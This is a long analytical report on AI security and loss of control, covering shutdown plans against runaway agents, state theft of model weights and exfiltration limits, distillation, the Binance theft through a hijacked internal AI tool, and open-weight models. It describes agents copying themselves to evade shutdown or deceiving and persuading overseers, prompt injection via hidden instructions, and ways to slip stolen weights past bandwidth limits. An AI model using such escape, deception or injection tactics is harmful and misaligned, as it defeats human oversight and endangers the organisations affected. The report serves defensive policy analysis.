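A sufficiently capable system might defeat any of these plans. IST acknowledges that AI systems act faster than people can respond and that by Level 4 they may already be in use at scale. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order. A capable adversary could also deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown.

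Gruetzemacher agrees that no response can help once people can no longer regain control, and argues for making that situation less likely. Power plants could keep physical off switches that no software can override, and robots could require regular authorisation from hardware under human control. These barriers do not require people to outwit the AI system, but the system might still persuade the people who control the switches.

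The usual reply is that early and partial failures are more likely than a sudden takeover. IST's working group expects people to lose control gradually. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. The incidents of summer 2026 fit this view, since the agents did harm but people could still stop them. Eight of Apollo's 12 concrete scenarios are bounded and four are extinctions, but these counts aren't evidence for this view because they reflect what writers have imagined rather than how likely each outcome is.

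The reply is a convincing reason to prepare, because a plan that works only against clumsy agents would still protect hospitals from them. It is a less convincing reason to expect society to learn from small failures before a large one. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and have repeatedly found reasons to dismiss warning signs. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July supports the point about warning signs.

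Gradual failure is also hard to cover in an emergency plan, because there may be no moment when anyone would declare an emergency. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", and Bollinger and colleagues observe that people check an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful. Apollo recommends that organisations give each AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and keep it out of some critical settings altogether. A hospital, for example, can do this without waiting for a new law, but it will lose some of the convenience that made the agent attractive.

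## Theft of a model by a foreign state

Plans for stopping a runaway AI agent depend on access to the computers it runs on, or on a government that will help get that access. A foreign state that stole a frontier model would run it on its own computers and would not want to stop it. The developer would have no influence over the model after the theft, so it has to protect the weights beforehand. It can make them much harder to steal, but probably not hard enough to keep out the best intelligence services.

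### What the thief gains

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training effort without paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model would also need the chips, the data and the methods. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit) and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, many more engineers know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

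A large state could afford to train such a model itself, so it would value a stolen one less for the money saved than for the time saved and the chance to examine a rival's tools. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and his warning does not show that China plans to steal one. But a security service that regards a model as a threat has both defensive and offensive reasons to want a copy.

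As with openly released weights, the developer's filters, customer checks and monitoring do not come with a stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy of the file. Even if it does, it cannot revoke or alter the stolen copy, and nobody can count how many more have been made. The thief does not receive later versions, so the stolen model loses commercial value as better models appear. But its ability to find flaws in software stays dangerous until the potential victims have fixed those flaws.

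### Five levels of security

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national-security officials, and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest type of attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
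| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The same agencies appear at Levels 4 and 5, and the levels differ in how badly those agencies want the model. The developer can influence this only by building a less desirable model. Because RAND defined the levels by the attacker, a company can also drop a level without changing anything, for example when AI tools give criminals skills that only states used to have. RAND left open which level each model needs, described the debate as lively, and did not argue that every model needs Level 5.

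### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below Level 3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council employee who has examined how the two companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at Level 3.

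Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). The objection is fair, because an outsider cannot easily see who can open which files and could overestimate or underestimate the vulnerability. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

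But Anthropic and its critics disagree less than they seem to. Even a company fully at Level 3 could not reliably keep out a capable state, and Anthropic does not claim that it can. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who exploit unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and adds that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. The remark about insiders lends Rosen some support, because Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, though perhaps not the most sophisticated ones.

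The obstacle to reaching Level 3 is mostly cost. In 2024 RAND listed urgent steps for developers, such as keeping the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outside experts to attempt realistic break-ins. It judged most of them feasible within about a year. If the reported assessments are right, two of the richest companies in the field have still not fully secured themselves against criminals more than two years later. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Up to Level 3, such a requirement could work without secret intelligence or a government building.

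Companies have not always aimed even that high. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report, examined their published commitments in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete benchmark for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

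### Has a state already stolen a model?

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The December 2026 reports on OpenAI and Anthropic warn of what a theft could do but do not name a stolen model. RAND, however, counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. It cited news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, but nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak.

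The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. An intelligence service gains by keeping a theft secret, and a company that discovers one has reason to worry about how customers and investors would react. Under California's law, the company must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If the suspicion is correct, such hackers can breach networks whose defenders have far more experience than an AI company's, and government help may not be enough to prevent the theft of a model.

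### A draft standard for Level 5

RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed to stop the most capable states might take about five years to develop. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force of more than 50 people from AI companies, chip makers, data centres and government is now trying to prepare them so that US developers can switch to Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches Level 5.

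The task force's 2026 draft standard aims to keep Level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It contains 43 security requirements, called controls, in ten families. The task force adapted them from the US government's general catalogue of controls and included only those that take years to prepare.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and communications | 11 | A physical limit on how fast data can leave |
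| Supply chain | 9 | Inspecting components for tampering |
| Buying systems and services | 5 | Writing security features into contracts for chips |
| System integrity | 5 | Chips that run only approved, signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights |
| Buildings | 3 | Double-door entrances that admit one person at a time |
| Staff | 3 | Background checks, repeated every 13 to 18 months |
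| Software configuration | 1 | Only vetted programs may run next to the weights |
| Identification | 1 | Chips must prove their identity to one another |
| Programme management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |

Under this design, the weights sit in enclaves, which are small networks inside a single building with no direct connection to one another. Researchers can test new code on less sensitive systems in a larger secure network around the enclaves. Neither the enclaves nor the larger network has any link to the internet, so a developer could not serve ordinary customers from inside. The developer's own staff could use the model, as could a government client in the same network, but the company would have to give up most of its usual business with the model.

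Much of the security against this kind of theft has to be in place long before it is needed, because a company cannot add it all within a month of discovering that its new model can break into banks. Builders have to put shielding into the walls, because a spy with the right equipment can reconstruct data from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, and this shielding is hard to add to a large existing data centre. Before a chip design goes to the factory, its designers have to include features such as memory that the surrounding computer cannot read. Staff with access to the weights have to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's own, and investigators then interview them and people who know them.

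The draft contains many controls but leaves several questions open, including how to vet staff who are not US citizens, whether chips with the required features will be ready in time, and whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings.

### A limit on outgoing data

The control on outgoing data can work even after an intruder has got in. Suppose a hacker has reached a one-terabyte file of weights. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so the hacker could finish over a weekend, before staff return. At 1 megabit per second, copying takes about three months, which gives the security team much longer to notice. A hacker who used only a tenth of that slower connection to attract less attention would need about two and a half years.

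Researchers could still work under the slower limit, because one megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, far more than a team can read. The method relies on a model being much larger than its answers. It also needs hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a limit set there.

The theft could take less than three months, though. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model could compress the file to half its size and finish in about 46 days. If the developer keeps copies at four sites, each with its own connection, the thief could take a different quarter of the uncompressed file from each and finish in 23 days. This is one reason RAND advises keeping few copies. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the draft requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times.

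A popular chatbot cannot have this protection because it has to send out too much data. If a million people are each receiving ten words a second, the service sends about 480 megabits per second, and a thief with that much capacity could copy the terabyte in under five hours. The task force leaves the exact limit to be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

### Stolen research methods

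Limiting connection speed does not protect ideas, because a 1,000-word memo would pass through the 1-megabit limit in about a twentieth of a second, and an employee can memorize its contents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI models or make them cheaper to train.

Such methods are worth stealing. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a state that stole two years of a rival's improvements could reach the same result with an eighth of the chips.

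Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes by which methods can leak. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or deceiving employees, and other routes that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for all attackers, including amateurs. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole. The first two security levels require little beyond good practice, and the third adds formal classification of documents and a programme against insider threats. At the top two levels, a company would restrict its researchers' travel and conversations and might need government help to vet them.

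These restrictions would harm research more than securing the weights would, since researchers improve methods largely by discussing them. There is a decent case for protecting the weights first, because someone who steals a method must still get chips and data and train a model, whereas stolen weights can be used the same day. But some discoveries are dangerous if stolen, even without the model that made them. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten the encryption that protects financial systems and government secrets.

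### Training a rival on a model's answers

In distillation, a company sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes contentious when a competitor does it without permission.

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts by Chinese AI firms to extract and replicate Claude's abilities, and a suspected Russian spying campaign that used Claude (CNA, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of using fake accounts, networks of intermediaries and exchanges harvested from other users (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation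 Attacks*, 2026).

The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a similar warning that week, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six China-based firms and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. They also alleged that China's government may have known about the extraction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026), but this does not show that the government ordered it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing competitors' methods as attacks. The agencies' warning makes the basic claim more credible, though they may have relied partly on the companies' own evidence.

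Distillation gives a rival less than theft does. The rival gets only an imitation of the model, and needs its own chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. But it can choose which answers to train on, so it can leave out the refusals. Limiting outgoing data hardly helps, because the developer sells the answers and has to send them out. Even the 1-megabit connection could carry a million answers of 1,000 words each in about 13 hours.

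A developer can make distillation more expensive by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's written reasoning, which teaches a rival more than the final answer does. But the reasoning can be hard to hide. Researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations, that let them move reasoning records from one model to another. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), this could have made it cheaper to build a rival by distillation. OpenAI can repair such a flaw, but it cannot investigate a company in China, see the accounts that company has opened with Google, or impose sanctions.

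### What only a state can supply

AI developers depend on governments for good intelligence about attackers. A government may learn from its own spying that a foreign service has targeted a particular company or recruited one of its engineers. Rosen argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments, but the government can share those only with people who hold security clearances. Nevo therefore proposes faster clearances for key staff and regular reports on attempts to steal, alter or sabotage models.

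Companies also struggle to vet their staff and hardware. A private employer can check people using only records it may lawfully obtain, and the task force calls such vetting inherently limited. Nevo notes that stricter screening might require changes to employment law, for which the rules on US nuclear plants offer a precedent. A company can inspect the chips it buys, but it cannot easily trace every component through several countries. Nevo would assign that tracing to the US Department of Commerce. Some of the best security equipment, such as the NSA's most trusted encryption devices, is available only to the government and its contractors.

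Under Nevo's plan, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would also test strategically important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot match. Government departments would then build highly secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The state would own these and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

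### The costs of state help

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not buy enough security by themselves. First, they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Both are good reasons for a government to set requirements and pay for some of the work, but they do not determine how closely the government should be involved.

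State protection would make AI development more secret. If only people with security clearances could enter a company's buildings and read its records, an outside investigation like METR's into the Hugging Face attack would need cleared investigators and official permission to publish. The public would have to trust the company's claims about its security level, and perhaps about its safety record.

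The government would also gain leverage over the company. A company would find it hard to refuse the government's requests if its staff needed official clearances and its best model ran in a state-owned building. Since June 2026, the US government has been able to withdraw a commercial model from foreign users by administrative order. A law could limit the conditions that officials may attach to security help, but informal pressure would be hard to prove.

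Isolating systems and restricting employees' access would also slow research, and Rosen accepts that it could delay new models. Nevo replies that the government can develop the tools now without requiring anyone to use them, so preparing for Level 5 does not itself slow progress. This is mostly right, though a developer still has to pay for shielded buildings and special chips years before it knows whether it will need them. Some of these security measures also protect against the model itself. For example, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through an internal service with internet access, and the draft standard would prohibit that connection.

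These drawbacks grow steeply between Level 3 and Level 5, which is a reason to treat the levels differently. A government could require Level 3 of every frontier developer now and send inspectors to check, with little secrecy and little new leverage. It could also share warnings about attackers with only modest drawbacks. State-run buildings make sense only for models whose theft would seriously endanger the public. Somebody other than the developer should decide which models those are, because a developer that admits its model needs Level 5 can no longer sell it over the internet. The decision would have to cover every company with a comparable model, since a foreign service that wants those abilities will steal the least protected one.

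## Hijacked AI tools: the Binance theft

A thief who copies a model's weights still has to find computers to run it on. Taking over an AI agent that a company already runs can be easier, because the company has given it computers, data and permissions. In October 2026, hackers used an AI tool belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, as a step in stealing about $6.3 billion, which may be the largest financial theft ever. The developer of the model inside such a tool has little control over what the tool is allowed to do, so the deployer has to provide most of the defence, and existing law requires little of deployers outside a few regulated industries.

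### From June to October

Binance published its first findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. While setting up an AI coding tool in June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a program that hackers had tampered with. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a person familiar with the incident said that an advertisement had placed the fake version above the real one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers knew what the engineer's job was and who else worked on the wallets.

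In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company messaged the engineer on a recruitment platform. After several interviews, including a video call with the "chief executive", they gave the engineer a coding test to download. The test contained malware, which Binance's security software missed.

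On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used their access to one developer's computer and credentials stolen from the other to run a malicious program on the service that authorises transfers. They stole almost $400 million in the first transactions and $1.4 billion in bitcoin soon afterwards (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*).

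Binance received an alert and suspended withdrawals, but the hackers had given themselves authority over a wallet, and Binance had no ready procedure for revoking that authority. The transfers continued for nearly four hours, at an average of about $27 million a minute. Other companies helped freeze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the stolen funds, and Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses.

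This account is provisional. Binance at first blamed a single laptop and later found more points of entry. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The company has hired an outside security firm to check its findings.

### The case against North Korea

Within three days of the theft, the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a hacking group that works for the North Korean state. North Korea called the accusation "absurd". The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korea accounts for almost 90 per cent of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record. The FBI also blames TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025.

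That record makes North Korea the obvious suspect, and the sham interviews resemble its earlier campaigns, but anyone can copy a well-known method. Tracing the money afterwards doesn't help much either, because Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, believes that TraderTraitor quickly sells its takings to Chinese money launderers, who then move them. The attribution therefore depends largely on trusting the FBI, though the bureau has tracked this group for years and published a list of the addresses it used. The attacker's patience and funding matter most for Binance's defences, because such an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. The exchange says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026.

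### Two ways to take over a running agent

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent will read. It works because a model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or file as a single stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise job applications, and one applicant has added a line in white text telling the agent to email out the salary records. If the agent complies, the applicant has directed it without logging in to anything.

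Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, which helps, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model ignores 99 per cent of planted instructions and an attacker plants 200, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. For a model that ignores 99.9 per cent, the chance is still about 18 per cent. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so they overstate the risk from an attacker who only repeats one trick and understate the risk from one who learns from each failure.

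The other way is to steal credentials, such as an employee's password or the secret key that a program uses to identify itself. The agent then follows the thief's instructions as it would the employee's. The thief doesn't have to trick the model, so training it to spot planted instructions doesn't help. The developer may see only that the requests come from a paying company, not who is typing them. The deployer can require a second proof of identity, but malware on an employee's computer can act after the employee has logged in.

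Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. As Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* points out, Binance's report does not explain how they used the tool. They may have altered it, planted instructions for it, or used it with the access of the engineer whose computer they controlled. The last possibility requires the least additional work.

### Why the deployer's permissions matter most

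However a hijacker gets in, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Two exchanges could build tools on the same model, one that can read code and suggest changes and another that can install software on any engineer's computer. A hijacker would see some code at the first exchange but might reach the wallets at the second. Because the model is identical in both tools, the developer could not tell from it which exchange was in danger. The developer could forbid the model to install software, but would then lose every customer who needs that for honest work.

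Much of the danger comes from agents that have more authority than the people instructing them. If a junior engineer can use an agent to do things they could not do alone, so can anyone who takes over their account. The deployer can prevent this by giving the agent only the permissions of whoever is asking, and by requiring a second person to approve changes to critical systems. The deployer can also deny access to passwords to any agent that reads outsiders' documents.

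A developer can make these precautions easier by supplying cautious default settings and a record of which person requested each action. The deployer can still switch them off, and may want to because safeguards can make an agent perform worse.

### How much the AI tool mattered

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the hackers' use of the victim's AI. The rest was a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

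Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, drew a different lesson, saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). He may well be right about hacking in general, but the only AI Binance has identified in this attack was its own. Zhao also has an interest in an explanation that spreads the blame across the industry. Segal has a reason to dwell on fake interviews, because his firm sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. He admits, though, that nobody can offer a reliable way to spot a fake interview.

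The available evidence mostly favours Segal. Even the laundering, which moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, looked to Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic like ordinary automation under human supervision rather than the work of an AI agent. If Segal is right that this is the first large theft in which the victim's AI tools have come up, TraderTraitor took $1.4 billion from Bybit without help from such tools. However, the thieves may have used AI even for steps that did not require it, and nobody outside the group knows who or what wrote the recruiter's messages.

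The AI tool helped the hackers at an important point, when they controlled one engineer's computer and needed to reach colleagues who worked on the wallets. Without it, they would have had to find another route, perhaps by deception, which had already worked once in June. The tool was therefore probably a shortcut, and Binance would still have been vulnerable if it had used no AI. But such shortcuts become more valuable to hackers as companies give their agents more to do. If the tool had been able to authorise transfers itself, the hackers might not have needed the wallet developers.

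### Illicitly resold access

Hackers may also want a model for their own work. Instead of stealing one, they could use an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one from an illicit reseller. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly used fake accounts and intermediaries similarly to gain access.

A reseller may open accounts under false names or use stolen keys, then pass strangers' requests through them for a fee. The developer sees the reseller's account but not the buyer. It can still respond by checking who its customers are, canceling leaked keys, limiting what new accounts may spend, and looking for accounts whose requests seem to come from many unrelated people.

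Resellers are hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to resellers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 900 resellers and about 10,000 honest customers. Because most flagged accounts would be honest, the developer has to investigate before closing them, and resellers keep trading in the meantime. Requiring strict identity checks only for the abilities most useful to hackers would inconvenience far fewer people than checking everyone. Developers could also tell one another about the resellers they ban, since otherwise a banned reseller can open accounts with a competitor. None of these measures would affect a hacker who switches to an open model.

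### Who owes which duty

The law places most AI-specific duties on developers, and those duties fit the Binance theft poorly. The loss was more than six times the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53, but the statute counts a cyberattack or theft only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here the hackers were giving the orders. The statute also excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, so a lawyer would have to settle how much the model contributed, the question on which Segal and Zhao disagree. The EU requires developers to secure their most capable models, but this duty does not cover the permissions a customer chooses for an agent.

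SB 53 places no duties on a deployer such as Binance. The EU's AI Act regulates deployers, but mainly in "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and report serious incidents to the developer. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, and an internal tool for engineers would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

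Financial law comes closer. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and authorised crypto firms to limit access to their systems to what approved work requires. This covers excessive permissions given to AI tools as well as to people. A separate EU law makes authorised firms that hold customers' cryptocurrency liable for losses attributable to them, up to the market value of the lost cryptocurrency at the time of the loss. Whether either law applied to the Binance theft depends on which of the group's companies held the assets. The resilience act also requires firms to send the regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The hackers finished in under four hours, so a report sent on time could still have arrived too late for the regulator to stop them.

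These rules cover finance. A software company or factory that gives an agent the same broad permissions may face only general security law, and the US authorities have mostly offered advice. In 2024, the FBI issued a nonbinding recommendation that companies with access to large amounts of cryptocurrency let networked devices run only approved programs. This restriction might have stopped both infected downloads at Binance, but it is hard to impose on engineers, who run new code all day.

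Outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, the deployer generally has no legal duty to tell the model's developer about a hijacking. A financial regulator may therefore learn of an attack while the developer, the only company that could change the model or warn its other customers, does not. Requiring deployers to report hijackings to the developer would be a small burden, and a developer that had received a report could no longer claim ignorance if the same method worked against another customer.

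The employee who uses the tool owes duties mainly to the employer, under a contract and workplace rules. Segal points out that a sham job interview gives the victim a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the malware means admitting they looked for another job on a company laptop. He does not claim that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report such mistakes, and says that almost none have done so.

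## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

If hackers take over a customer's AI agent, the developer of a closed model can cut off that customer's access, but an open-weight developer can't, because its users run their own copies. On 4 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became the most capable model anyone could download. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can retrieve every copy. Other governments have little influence over what Moonshot releases next, so they depend mostly on how well their own countries can withstand misuse.

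### What Moonshot can still do

Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot first offered the model on 23 October, only through its own online service, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have filtered requests, closed accounts or withdrawn the model. It still has these powers over people who use its service, but not over people who have downloaded the weights.

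A developer can release a model under a licence that forbids hacking, for example, and sue anyone who breaks it. This may deter a company with assets and a reputation, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal gang. The developer can also publish a safer version, but users who prefer the old one can keep it. If it discovers a new danger, it can warn the public, but it has no complete list of users because people pass copies on to one another.

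Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall copies, monitor how people use them or keep the model's safeguards in place. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, notes that this loss of control is permanent. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, had few safeguards against hacking to begin with. It refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack on a simulated corporate network cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. A real network may be harder to break into.

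Filtering the training data gives the more lasting protection that Bengio and colleagues describe, but it probably works better for biology than for hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to repair software can also be used to break it.

### How much time a closed developer's safeguards buy

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated the gap in overall ability between open and closed models. He took an open model's score on an index designed to compare models over time, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, and counted the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached by 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and 93 days, or about three months, on 3 December. Kimi had not become worse in that time, but the figure grows by one each day until somebody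 publishes a better open model.

In October, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap in hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The highest-scoring open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, the Cyber ECI, was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates concern different skills and different open models, and Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi's weights. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since compared Kimi with closed models on three simulated networks. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, which suggests a gap of about five months.

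The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that models may have seen the public questions in training.

Even perfect safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability from criminals only until open models catch up. Suppose a company releases a model in June that can break into corporate networks, and nobody gets past its safeguards. If open models are five months behind, criminals can download a similar model in November. With Barry's gap, the date would be December or January. Raschka's three months would make it September, but that figure describes general ability, so it is a poor guide to any particular danger.

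In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite US government testers who rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

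Defenders may have less time than the gap suggests, because they have to fix each flaw and get the fix to users. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release one, so a developer could give defenders more time by warning them at that stage.

The gap can also narrow while officials plan around it. AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of six to ten months through most of 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. That month, Kimi's predecessor, K3, still looked weak in results on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. It failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

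### Abilities that appear after testing

Tests before release tend to understate what people will later do with a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "non-model gains" for improvements in ability that don't require a better base model.

People can get better results from a model by using more computing power when they run it, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try again. The paper calls this inference gain. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a tester who allows five attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, but an attacker who allows 200 has about a 98 per cent chance. With one new technique of this kind, a small model from the Qwen family performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

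Systems gain comes from additions such as better instructions, software tools and further training for a narrow task. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Outsiders can often build such systems cheaply, and once they publish the design, anyone can copy it.

Asset gain comes from resources the developer's testers lack, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of secret software flaws. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the effect because the owners keep these assets private. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have.

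Any developer that learns of a new technique can test its model again. A closed developer can then tighten its safeguards, but one that has published the weights can do nothing about the copies, so it needs a much wider safety margin before release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For an open model, that time is unlimited, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

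Running a model with extra computing can make up for a weaker base model only within limits, which is somewhat reassuring, and defenders can use the same techniques. But these techniques also shrink the lead of closed models, since an attacker can spend more on running an open model instead of trying to get past a closed model's safeguards.

### Does anyone have a plan for loss of control?

Most research on controlling AI systems assumes that the operator wants to control them. OpenAI made serious mistakes in July, but it had records of what its agents did and staff who could stop them. Someone running Kimi on rented computers may have neither, and may have deliberately trained the model to ignore its limits. Some safety researchers have concluded that nobody has a plan for handling loss of control in open models.

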